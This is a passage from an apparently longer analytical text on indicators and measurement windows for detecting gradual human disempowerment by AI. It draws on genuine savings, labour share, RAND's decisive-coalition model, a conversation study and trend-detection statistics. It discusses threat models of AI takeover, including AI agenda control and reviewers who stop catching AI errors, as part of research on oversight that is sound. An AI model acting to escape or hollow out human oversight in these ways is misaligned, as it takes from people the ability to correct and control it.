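genuine savings = net investment in machines and buildings + investment in skills − depletion of natural resources

Some versions of genuine savings also subtract pollution damage. Hanley, Dupuy and McLaughlin's *Genuine savings and sustainability* calls the measure the leading economic indicator of a country's sustainable development, although its record at predicting consumption varies.

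Here is a small oil-producing country with a constant population:

| Year | Consumption | Net investment in machines and buildings | Investment in skills | Oil used up | Genuine savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 3 | 9 | −2 |
| 2 | 103 | 4 | 3 | 11 | −4 |
| 3 | 106 | 4 | 3 | 13 | −6 |

Consumption grows by about 3% a year, but the country loses 12 units of wealth in three years. If its oil was worth 153 at the start and these trends continue, the oil will run out at the end of year nine, when consumption has reached 124. The machines, buildings and skills added by then will be worth 63 and, at a return of 5%, will earn about 3 a year, whereas the oil brought in 25 in its last year. If the country had put all its oil income into schools and factories, its genuine savings would have been positive, because it would have exchanged one stock for another.

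Adding the items together assumes that a gain in one can make up for a loss in another, which economists call *weak sustainability*. Defenders of *strong sustainability* reply that some losses have no substitute. This is a serious difficulty when judging AI, because more computing power may not compensate people for losing the ability to switch AI off. If Plenty gains data centres worth 30 in one year and loses farmland worth 5, its genuine savings are +25. Economists define wealth as the assets from which people derive well-being, so data centres that no longer serve anyone shouldn't count. But an accountant who only recorded prices would include them and give false reassurance.

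### A test on British data since 1765

According to the theory, genuine savings per person in any year should equal the *present value* of all later changes in consumption per person. Present value gives less weight to later gains. At a discount rate of 2.5% a year, a gain of £100 counts as £61 if it comes in twenty years and about £8 if it comes in a hundred.

Greasley, Hanley and colleagues (2014), in *Testing genuine savings as a forward-looking indicator of future well-being*, compared this prediction with British history. They assembled investment data going back to 1765, and measured later well-being by real wages over the whole period and by consumption from 1870. They looked 20, 50 and 100 years ahead and fitted a line:

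present value of later gains = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × genuine savings per person

If the theory is exactly right, β<sub>0</sub> is 0 and β<sub>1</sub> is 1, so every extra pound of savings leads to gains worth a pound. For consumption, with the 2.5% discount rate, they found these values of β<sub>1</sub>:

| What counts as investment | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines, buildings and overseas assets | 1.46 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
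| The same, minus depletion of natural resources | 0.65 | −0.28 | 0.68 |
| The same, plus education (genuine savings) | 1.14 | 0.20 | 1.04 |
| The same, plus 30 years of technological progress | 0.60 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

Over a century, the estimate gets closer to 1 as the definition of investment gets broader. Greasley and colleagues conclude that genuine savings can be a forward-looking indicator for periods of up to a hundred years. Officials could calculate this figure from a single year's accounts, which makes the result impressive, but it needs several qualifications.

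The prediction also requires the intercept, β<sub>0</sub>, to be 0, and the data nearly always failed this stricter test. For genuine savings over a hundred years, the fitted line predicts a gain of £241 per person (in 2000 prices) even when savings are zero, which is about half the average gain in the sample.

The hundred-year result also rests on little independent evidence. It uses starting years from 1870 to 1909, and the century after 1870 shares 61 years with the century after 1909. All of these periods cover the same country and many of the same events. Over twenty years, the same starting years give a slope of −0.37, so higher savings tended to come before smaller gains. Genuine savings were rising to a peak of about 9% of GDP around 1910, and someone judging the country's direction could not have foreseen the First World War from them.

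The discount rate also matters. When Greasley and colleagues used real wages instead of consumption, the hundred-year slope for genuine savings was 2.71 at a discount rate of 2.5% and 1.02 at 3.5%. Someone using the 3.5% rate would call the prediction excellent, but someone using 2.5% would conclude that genuine savings had missed most of what made wages rise.

Adding technology brings the estimates for wages closer to 1, but it makes the indicator harder to use at the time. The researchers valued technological progress by how much productivity grew over the following 20 or 30 years, which they could mostly look up. Someone making the calculation in 1870 would have had to forecast it. The amount added has also become large. With a 20-year horizon, it averaged about 2% of GDP in the late eighteenth century and 21% in the second half of the twentieth. Anyone calculating genuine savings for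 a society with advanced AI would have to put a value on future AI progress, which is one of the things people disagree about most.

Genuine savings could also have caused false alarms. They were negative during both world wars, yet the present value of consumption gains over the following fifty years was positive for every starting year in the data. The economist Jack Pezzey has argued that a negative figure should be a reliable warning, even though a positive one guarantees nothing. His derivation assumes an economy that already makes the best possible use of its resources, which a country at war does not.

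Greasley and colleagues corrected for population growth, which shrinks each person's share of the existing capital. The corrected savings were negative for the whole nineteenth century, even though real wages rose over the hundred years after every starting year they could test. They suspect that their rough estimate of total wealth made the correction too large.

World Bank economists had earlier compared many countries over twenty-year periods and found both kinds of error. Genuine savings are therefore more useful for questioning a favourable trend in consumption than for forecasting. If consumption is rising while savings are negative, anyone judging the trend should find out what the country is using up and whether it can be replaced.

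### Measuring human influence

National accounts don't record who can change an AI system's instructions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any sudden takeover. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over those roles, the pressure to serve people weakens. The paper proposes indicators for each area:

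- In the economy, researchers could track labour's share of income, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision.
- In culture, they could track how much of the most popular content comes mainly from AI, and how common and how deep people's relationships with AI systems are.
- In government, they could track how complex laws have become (a rough guide to whether people can understand them), the role of AI in courts and policymaking, and whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes.

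A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, has begun some of this monitoring by gathering indicators of AI's influence on economic, cultural and social systems, along with related news.

Most such indicators measure how widely people use AI, which isn't enough to tell whether they are gaining or losing power. If every programmer in a country lets AI write all the code, they may no longer understand their own products, or they may be building things that none of them could have built before. One person can experience both. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher there, says AI lets him make apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make. He also writes down his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

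Researchers can add evidence about how people use AI. They could interview programmers, watch them work, and ask them to explain or repair code without help. They could also find out whether managers examine AI decisions before approving them.

A more formal approach is to calculate power as the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. But this measure can be badly wrong if it ignores what people know. For example, someone might have a remote control with a thousand unlabelled buttons, each of which produces a different future. They could in principle bring about any of those futures, but have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of pressing the right button first time.

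Indicators of human influence should also record how many people hold it and who they are. One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* doubted that the kind of failure it describes was plausible if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its designers intended. He was more worried that some people would use AI to gain far more power than others. An indicator of "human" control would not show this, because it would stay at 100% even if ten people controlled everything.

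### What the US labour share can show

The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026) that employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Gross domestic income is everything that people, companies and governments earn from production in the country, including the money that covers wear on buildings and equipment.

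This series measures one of the main channels described in *Gradual Disempowerment*. If companies need workers less, they may have less reason to care what workers want, and a government that relies less on taxing wages may have less reason to keep people employed and educated. A long decline would therefore be concerning even if total income grew, but a few quarters of data aren't enough to establish one.

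But the labour share can fall while pay rises. If total income goes from 100 to 110 and pay goes from 50.5 to 54.6, employees earn 8% more, but their share falls from 50.5% to 49.6%. The share can also fall because profits rise, because more people work for themselves, or because equipment wears out faster. Economists had documented a falling US labour share well before today's AI systems existed, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

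The labour share also doesn't measure who makes decisions. Managers could keep their salaries while approving whatever an AI system recommended, and the labour share wouldn't move. If an elected government owned the AI companies and paid the profits to everyone, labour might receive only 20% of income while voters remained in charge. A judge using the labour share as evidence about influence would also need to know who receives the income from capital, and whether workers could still stop an essential service by going on strike.

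### RAND's model of decisive coalitions

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to measure influence over decisions more directly. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if removing any one member would end this power.

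Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human. We can apply these measures to an invented water board that votes by simple majority:

| Members of the board | Minimal coalitions | Size of each | All human | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 people | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
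| 3 people and 2 AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 people and 4 AI systems | 35 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

When automation reduces the board from five people to three, fewer people can take part in decisions, although people still make all of them. Moon and Boudreaux call this *human disenfranchisement*. Giving votes to AI systems is *AI enfranchisement*. If two AI members join the board, the three people can still win any vote by agreeing. If four join, the people need at least one AI vote to win, and the AI systems can win without any human votes.

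AI can also reduce human influence without having a vote, by choosing which options people see. Boudreaux considers this route, *agenda control*, the most subtle because people don't know what they are missing. Suppose the board has five human members, but an AI system reads ten proposals and sends them only two. If we count only votes on those two, the result is the same as in the top row of the table. But no group of board members can adopt any of the other eight, and the AI system can block each one by itself. A judge would have to count coalitions over all ten proposals, which is possible only if somebody keeps a record of what the system discarded.

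The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. RAND gives several reasons why people might be unable to leave it. The AI systems in control would have to decide to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. But the number of coalitions isn't enough to identify this danger, so anyone judging the outcome also has to look at who belongs to them. A village where every decision needs the consent of all hundred residents also has one minimal coalition, and so does a country with a human dictator.

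The formal rules may also be out of date. The table would still show ten all-human coalitions even if the five people on the board always followed an AI adviser. Boudreaux therefore also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks each system covers.

A fall in the rate at which human reviewers override an AI system can mean that the system makes fewer errors or that the reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose the system is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so they override it in 8% of cases. A few years later, the override rate is 1.6%. The system may now be wrong in only 2% of cases, with reviewers still catching 80% of the errors, or it may still be wrong in 10%, with reviewers catching only 16% of them. In the first case, 0.4% of all decisions contain an uncorrected mistake, and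 in the second, 8.4% do. An inspector could tell which has happened by secretly inserting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in important areas such as democratic government, the armed forces and essential infrastructure. They also want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making if necessary. Restoring it requires expertise, institutional knowledge and working arrangements for discussion, all of which can run down while a board's official membership stays the same.

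### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides data on what happens when individuals use AI. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Some of the researchers, including Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic. AI models classified the conversations so that the researchers didn't have to read users' messages.

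The study counts people as disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself. Someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars may be just as able to get where they want.

Because a transcript rarely reveals a person's true values, the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For instance, they rated a conversation as severe if the AI confirmed a user's delusion, or if the user let it make moral judgments or many personal decisions for them. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting having sent a message the AI wrote.

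| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality | 0.076%, about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048%, about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, about 1 in 5,600 |
| A severely vulnerable user, for example one in acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |

These rates are low, but a service with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The rate of moderate or severe potential was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% in those about health, but below 1% in those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. An overall average could therefore fall simply because more programmers started using the service.

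The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because the researchers saw each conversation separately and someone who regrets taking the AI's advice may never go back to mention it. They found no signs that users had adopted value judgments that weren't their own, but they warn that this can happen without the user noticing.

The evidence of change over time comes from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common in this sample, increasing sharply around June 2025. They also became more common within the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward those subjects doesn't fully explain the increase. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause.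 Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed.

Better AI could even produce such a rise by itself. Suppose 40 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying, a rate of 4%. If the model starts making fewer simple mistakes, users may submit 300 fewer complaints, and the same 40 conversations would be 5.7% of the remaining 700.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average, even when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average only when there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that users had acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own. Someone relying on user satisfaction could therefore be falsely reassured by some of the conversations that deserve the most concern.

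The study measures something narrower than *Gradual Disempowerment* does. A person could understand the world perfectly and act on their own values, yet have no influence over a government run by AI. Sharma and colleagues suggest one connection between the two. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If the teams' work is cheaper, it could replace work done by people alone, even if it reflects human values less well.

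### Trends that provoke resistance

An indicator that has been falling for ten years won't necessarily keep falling. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios rely too much on extending present trends. These scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse, such as one institution's decline weakening another, but leave out feedback that could slow or reverse it. They therefore describe a society sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition.

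Jedlička finds reasons in history to doubt this. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares new military technology to an open door that people can choose not to go through. He also points out that people act on what they believe is happening. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, fear of advanced AI could start a major social conflict before the AI arrives, a break he calls a "social singularity".

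His argument implies that a warning that worked may later look like a false alarm. If a report of declining human influence leads voters to demand new limits on AI, the decline may stop because of the report. Anyone judging a past warning should therefore record what people did in response before deciding whether it was wrong.

However, being able to resist doesn't mean people will succeed. Strikes work when employers need workers, and protests work when officials depend on public support. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that AI will weaken both kinds of influence, so if a society waits too long to resist, its opposition may no longer have any effect. It would help to count how often people try to take a decision back from AI and how often they succeed. A falling success rate would be more worrying than a falling number of attempts, since people may make fewer attempts because they are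 happy with the arrangement.

### A set of indicators

No single indicator covers present welfare, the stocks that sustain it and the ability to change course. A judge can use several with different weaknesses and report each separately. The table lists only the ways each indicator can mislead when nobody is trying to cheat, but institutions may also learn to game any indicator that affects them.

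| Indicator | What it measures | Error it guards against | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy and life satisfaction, with their recent trends | How people live now and whether life is improving | False alarm, when a poor society is recovering | Both can rise while people use up a stock |
| Genuine savings | Change in a country's total wealth | False reassurance from rising consumption | It can include assets that no longer serve people, and it can turn negative during a temporary crisis |
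| Number of people who can run essential services without AI | A stock of skill needed to change course | False reassurance from good service | Some lost skills no longer matter |
| Labour share of income | How much income people receive for their work | False reassurance from economic growth | It can fall while pay rises, and stay steady while AI takes over decisions |
| AI adoption, with interviews and tests of users | How widely people use AI and what it does for them | False alarm, when AI extends what people can do | Adoption figures alone don't separate gains from losses of power |
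| Human membership of minimal coalitions | Who can settle a decision | False reassurance from elections and boards that still meet | People may follow AI advice automatically or never see some options |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Whether people notice and correct AI mistakes | Both, because the override rate alone is ambiguous | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
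| Rate of severe cases in AI conversations | Risks to users' beliefs, values and actions | False reassurance from high user ratings | The rate can change because different people use or rate the service |
| Success rate of attempts to take decisions back from AI | Whether opposition still works | False alarm from extending a trend too far | People may attempt only the easy cases |

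## Deciding how long to measure

Most of these indicators mean little until someone has tracked them for a while. The *measurement window* is the period over which a judge gathers data before giving a verdict. If it is too short, the judge may rank two worlds in the wrong order or miss a real trend among random variation. If it is too long, it may end after the *point of no return*, the last moment when available action could still prevent a given bad future.

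### How long until the better world is ahead

In the six-state world, state E was good but certain to fall, and state D was bad but could still reach safety. Suppose a society starting in E produces 12 units of welfare a year for five years and then nothing. A society starting in D produces 3 units a year for five years and 10 a year after that.

| End of year | E, that year | D, that year | E, total so far | D, total so far |
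|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| 5 | 12 | 3 | 60 | 15 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 25 |
| 9 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 55 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 65 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 165 |

E has the higher total through year 9, when it leads 60 to 55. D moves ahead in year 10, 65 to 60, and stays ahead. Anyone who compares totals over fewer than 10 years will therefore rank the two societies wrongly.

Ten years isn't a general answer, because it depends on how long E's good period lasts. If that period and D's bad one both last *k* years, D catches up after

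k + k × (12 − 3) ÷ 10 = 1.9k years.

With *k* = 5 this is 9.5 years, but with *k* = 20 it is 38. Someone living in E's good period doesn't know *k*, so they can't work out how long a window they need. The result also depends on how much later years count. If each year counts 10% less than the one before, D doesn't overtake E until year 15, and if each counts 20% less, D never does.

D moves ahead on the latest reading in year 6, four years before it does on the totals, so it makes sense to report both. During the first five years, neither measure helps predict E's collapse, and neither does the trend, since welfare is flat in both societies. Measuring a stock might help. If E is living off a store of 60 units, the store is down to 48 after one year and 36 after two, so an inspector who counted it could predict the collapse while welfare was still at 12.

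The best evidence on how often short and long windows disagree comes from online companies. They run thousands of experiments a year, changing a service for some randomly chosen users and comparing them with everyone else. Most of these experiments last a few days to a few months, but the companies care about results over a quarter or a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, most of whom thought that a short-run effect rarely changes sign later. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

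The exceptions look a lot like E and D. Facebook gave some users a version of its feed with fewer rules against low-quality content such as clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than others and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active. YouTube did the reverse and ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Reversals were also more common when games pushed players hard to spend money, which raised revenue at first and then drove players away.

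This evidence is mildly reassuring about ordinary changes to a familiar product, but less so about radical changes, for which the experts said short-run results may be a poor guide. Companies tend to end routine experiments early if the effect is very large, so their long experiments rarely show dramatic effects. Sigerson and colleagues also acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Advanced AI would be a very large change, and some of its early benefits could come from using up skills or trust, much as clickbait's do.

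### How long until a trend stands out from noise

Even with only one world to judge, random variation can hide its direction. Atmospheric scientists have studied this problem because they need to know how long to run a monitoring station before it can detect a change in, say, ozone. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for the number of years of monthly readings:

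years needed = [(3.3 × σ ÷ ω) × √((1 + φ) ÷ (1 − φ))]<sup>2/3</sup>

- ω is the size of the real trend, in points per year.
- σ is the noise. It is the standard deviation of the monthly readings around the trend, after removing any seasonal pattern.
- φ is the correlation between the noise in one month and the next. If φ is 0, an unusually high month says nothing about the following month. If φ is 0.5, about half of the deviation carries over on average.
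- 3.3 reflects how much certainty the analyst wants. The analyst reports a trend only if the estimated slope is more than two standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time if there were no trend. The window is long enough that a real trend of size ω will pass this test 90% of the time. Achieving that 90% requires a further 1.3 standard errors, hence 3.3.

The exponent is 2/3 because a longer window adds readings and spreads them further apart in time, which gives the trend longer to build up.

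Suppose inspectors test human reviewers every month by planting errors in an AI system's work. The share of errors the reviewers catch falls by 0.2 percentage points a year, and the monthly results vary around that trend with a standard deviation of 1 point. If φ is 0, the inspectors need (3.3 × 1 ÷ 0.2)<sup>2/3</sup> = 16.5<sup>2/3</sup>, or about 6.5 years. By then the share has fallen by only 1.3 points, not much more than the standard deviation of the monthly results. If φ is 0.5, they need about 9.3 years, because bad months tend to follow one another and can be mistaken for a trend.

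| Situation | Years needed |
|---|---|
| Monthly readings, φ = 0 | 6.5 |
| Monthly readings, φ = 0.5 | 9.3 |
| Monthly readings, φ = 0.8 | About 13 |
| Monthly readings, φ = 0, trend half as steep | 10.3 |
| Monthly readings, φ = 0, change of instrument halfway through | About 10 |
| One reading a year, no correlation between years | About 15 |
| One reading a year, correlation of 0.5 between years | About 20 |

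Halving the trend multiplies the wait by 2<sup>2/3</sup>, or about 1.6. The slowest declines therefore take the longest to detect, which is a problem if the concern is a gradual loss of human influence. Infrequent readings also lengthen the wait. Many official statistics appear once a year, and with the same amount of noise in each reading, an annual series takes more than twice as long as a monthly one to reveal the same trend.

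Over a short window, a result of "no significant trend" is weak evidence that there is no trend. After three years of monthly readings with φ = 0, the inspectors would detect the decline in the example only about one time in six. If they missed it and announced that reviewers were holding up well, they would be giving false reassurance.

Some indicators reveal a trend much sooner than others, and a noisier one can be better if its trend is larger. Weatherhead and colleagues compared ultraviolet radiation at 14 American sites. Readings varied less in Tucson than in Detroit, so detecting a trend of 5% per decade would take 16 years in Tucson and 20 in Detroit. But past ozone losses suggested a larger trend in the north. Detecting the trend they expected at each site would take 26 years in Detroit and 30 in Tucson. Someone judging AI should prefer indicators that ought to change a lot if people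 are losing control, even if they are somewhat noisy.

The judge also has to estimate σ and φ before knowing how long to wait. A few years of data give a fairly good estimate of σ, but φ takes longer. For ozone readings from Tateno, with a trend of 0.3% a year, the formula gives a wait of 13.6 years. If the estimate of φ came from two years of data, the 95% interval for that wait would run from 9 to 20 years. With five years, it would still run from about 11 to 17.

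Changing the test partway through can distort a trend more than noise does. Suppose that halfway through their 6.5-year window, the inspectors switch to planted errors that are slightly easier to spot, which adds 1 point to every later result. Ignoring the switch would, on average, add a false upward trend of 0.23 points a year, enough to cancel the real decline. An analyst who allowed for a jump of unknown size would avoid this bias but need about 50% more time. Running the old and new tests side by side for a while would provide an estimate of the jump and save much of that extra time. Researchers need to take the same care when they replace an AI model that classifies conversations with a newer one.

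Hardship's life expectancy has risen by exactly four months in each of the past six years, so there is no noise and six years is plenty to establish the trend. Real data are rarely this regular, and even a clearly established trend describes only the years measured. Climate Data Guide's *Trend Analysis* notes that surface temperatures since 1850 show undeniable warming but include stretches of 10 to 15 years in which temperatures fell. Someone with data from only one of those stretches could have applied the formula correctly and still drawn the wrong conclusion about the century. The formula assumes a straight line with noise whose effects fade fairly quickly, and slow natural cycles violate that assumption.

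### How long until it is too late to act

More data would solve these problems if there were no deadline. The million-year clause in the earlier definition of collapse is an extreme case, since nobody could wait to see whether it held. For a verdict to be useful, the judge needs

start of measurement + window + time to respond < point of no return.

In Plenty, parliament lost control sometime between years 8 and 20. Suppose it was at the end of year 12, and that passing and enforcing a new law takes two years. If inspectors had tested reviewers monthly from the start of year 1 and found the decline in the earlier example after 6.5 years, the law would have taken effect after 8.5 years, 3.5 years before parliament lost control. If they had tested reviewers only once a year, they would have needed 15 years to find the decline, and their report, though correct, would have come three years too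 late for parliament to act on it.

Nobody knows in advance when the point of no return will come. It could come long before rulers look secure, if they have reached lock-in escape velocity. The judge can ask experts for a range of dates and work backwards from the early end, but has to accept that some measurement windows will then be too short to meet the usual standard of proof.

Accepting weaker evidence shortens the wait but causes more false alarms. Suppose the inspectors act when the estimated slope is one standard error below zero instead of two, and still want a 90% chance of detecting a real decline. The 3.3 in the formula becomes about 2.3, and the window shrinks from 6.5 years to 5.1. But if there is no trend, the chance that a single test wrongly indicates a decline rises from about 2% to 16%.

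Whether that is a good exchange depends on what they do with the answer. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that people are really losing control and that, if they are, there is a 10% chance of passing the point of no return before the next annual review. If the loss would cost 100 units of welfare, waiting for that review has an expected cost of

0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2.

A temporary restriction that prevented the loss for a year would be worth imposing if its downsides totaled less than 2 units. If the chance of passing the point of no return within the year were 50%, that limit would rise to 10 units, even though the evidence of a decline was no stronger.

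This calculation can justify almost any restriction on almost no evidence if somebody sets the possible loss high enough. The judge should therefore also require a minimum level of evidence and count the harm from restrictions that might be hard to lift. The calculation is most useful for measures that people can easily reverse, such as delaying an AI system's access to the power grid by a year.

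### When a decade holds a century of change

The windows so far have all been measured in calendar years, which may be the wrong unit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably produce a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. It illustrates this by imagining the events after 1925 happening ten times faster. Three months would separate the start of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

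Technology advancing ten times faster would be a problem only because people's thinking and institutions' responses would not speed up equally. Relative to technology, it would be as if people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Many institutions also have fixed timetables. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has to give at least 15 days' notice of its advisory meetings, which may help explain why it took almost a month after the trial results were out to hold a key meeting on a Covid vaccine. At ten times the pace, those 15 days would cover as much technological change as five months do now.

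Faster change makes trends steeper and easier to detect, but not by enough. Suppose the decline among Plenty's reviewers is ten times faster and the point of no return comes ten times sooner, while the noise and the monthly tests stay the same.

| | Ordinary pace | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Decline in errors caught, points a year | 0.2 | 2 |
| Years needed to detect it | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| Years until the point of no return | 12 | 1.2 |
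| Time left to respond | 5.5 years | None |

The deadline comes ten times sooner, but the inspectors detect the decline only 10<sup>2/3</sup>, or about 4.6, times sooner. To detect it ten times sooner, they would have to test reviewers ten times as often, about every three days, and the noise would have to remain uncorrelated over those shorter gaps. They would then need about eight months, leaving more than six months before the deadline. That still isn't enough if parliament takes two years to pass a law, so it would need to grant any emergency powers in advance.

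A judge could measure periods by technological progress instead of by the calendar. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* models the ordinary pace of progress as growth of about 1.25% a year in *total factor productivity*, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. A "technological year" would pass each time productivity rose by 1.25%, and over a technological century productivity would multiply by about 3.5. This measure directly fits the idea of a century of progress in a decade, but statisticians usually calculate productivity late and revise it afterwards.

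An official could also time reviews by research effort, the combined work of human researchers and AI systems doing equivalent work, and schedule one each time it doubles. The paper's figure for growth in human research effort is about 4% a year, a doubling roughly every 18 years. In its conservative scenario for the decade after AI matches human researchers, AI research effort grows fivefold each year, doubling about every five months. Tracking effort would give earlier warning than tracking productivity, because effort comes before results. But each step of progress takes more effort as easy discoveries run out and researchers duplicate each other's work, so a doubling of effort doesn't always produce the same amount of progress. By the paper's calculation, a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold.

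Different indicators would need to be measured over different lengths of time. The paper expects mathematics and computer science to speed up more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. In an example MacAskill gave 80,000 Hours, an ideal trial of how eating habits early in life affect lifespan would take about 70 years, however clever the researchers were. He also expects companies to hand work to AI much faster than governments do. A judge might therefore need to check the share of company decisions made by AI every month, but would still have to wait nearly two decades to observe how AI companions affect the way children turn out as adults.

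The forecast of a century of progress in a decade could be wrong. The paper discusses reasons why progress might speed up less, including shortages of laboratory equipment and experiments that researchers can only do one after another, but argues that these probably wouldn't prevent it. A judge doesn't have to settle this argument, because reviews scheduled by both the calendar and a measure of technological change will become more frequent only if progress speeds up.

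### Predicting late outcomes from early measurements

Another way to deal with a deadline is to predict the late outcome instead of waiting for it. Economists and medical researchers do this with *surrogates*, early measurements that stand in for a later result, as when doctors use tumour size to predict survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction. Their method has three steps:

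1. Take an older group of people for whom both the early measurements and the late outcome are available. Work out how to predict the late outcome from the early measurements.
2. Run an experiment on a new group, and collect only the early measurements. Use the same rule to predict each person's late outcome. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Compare the average index of people who received the treatment with that of people who didn't. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

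For example, suppose a city wants to know whether smaller classes will help more pupils finish school. In an experiment, smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. Among earlier pupils, each extra point in maths was associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a 0.3 percentage point higher chance. The predicted effect is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points, and the city can calculate it years before the pupils in the experiment finish school.

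The method requires the treated and untreated groups to be similar at the start, which random assignment ensures. It also needs two stronger assumptions. *Surrogacy* means that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measurements. If small classes also make pupils more confident, and confidence helps them finish school without raising their scores, the prediction will be too low. *Comparability* means that the early measurements predict the late outcome in the same way for the older pupils and the pupils in the study. If employers have stopped caring about exam results since the older pupils left school, a rule for predicting earnings from those results will be out of date.

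Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. In the late 1980s, a randomised trial assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers followed both groups for nine years. The programme raised average employment over that period by 6.4 percentage points. To see whether anyone could have known this sooner, Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later results and learned the prediction rule from 13,725 people in three other Californian locations. The table compares the index with a "naive" estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

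| Quarters of data | Naive estimate | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| True effect over 36 quarters | 6.4 | 6.4 |

After a year and a half, the index was very close to the true effect, while the naive estimate was almost twice as large. The programme pushed people to take any job quickly, so its effect was strongest early and then faded. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar success with revenue. After the first month, an index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of measured revenue.

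In the Riverside result, the index gave 1.1 points after one quarter, with a standard error of 0.3, so it was precise but badly wrong. The researchers could not have known from that quarter alone that they needed five more. They know that six quarters were enough because somebody had already collected nine years of data.

Comparability also failed a direct test. Among people with the same background and the same record over the first six quarters, later employment was about 1.1 points lower in Riverside than elsewhere. The estimate may still have been good because a gap that is the same for everybody cancels out when researchers compare treated with untreated people. But if they dropped the assumption of comparability entirely, the data would be consistent with any effect from −7.6 to +19.4 points. If they dropped surrogacy instead, the range would be −18.6 to +12.4. Both ranges include zero,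 so researchers couldn't have said whether the programme helped or harmed.

Sigerson and colleagues report, however, that at online companies a complicated index often does little better than the naive estimate, which is the short-run value of the outcome itself. This is partly because the companies mostly want to know whether a change is good or bad. In Riverside, too, the naive estimate correctly showed that the programme helped, and was wrong only about how much.

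### Why the index could fail after AI

Suppose a judge collects a century of data on many countries and works out how income, health and satisfaction predict the freedom of their citizens thirty years later. The judge then takes the same early measurements in Plenty and predicts that its people will still be free in year fifty.

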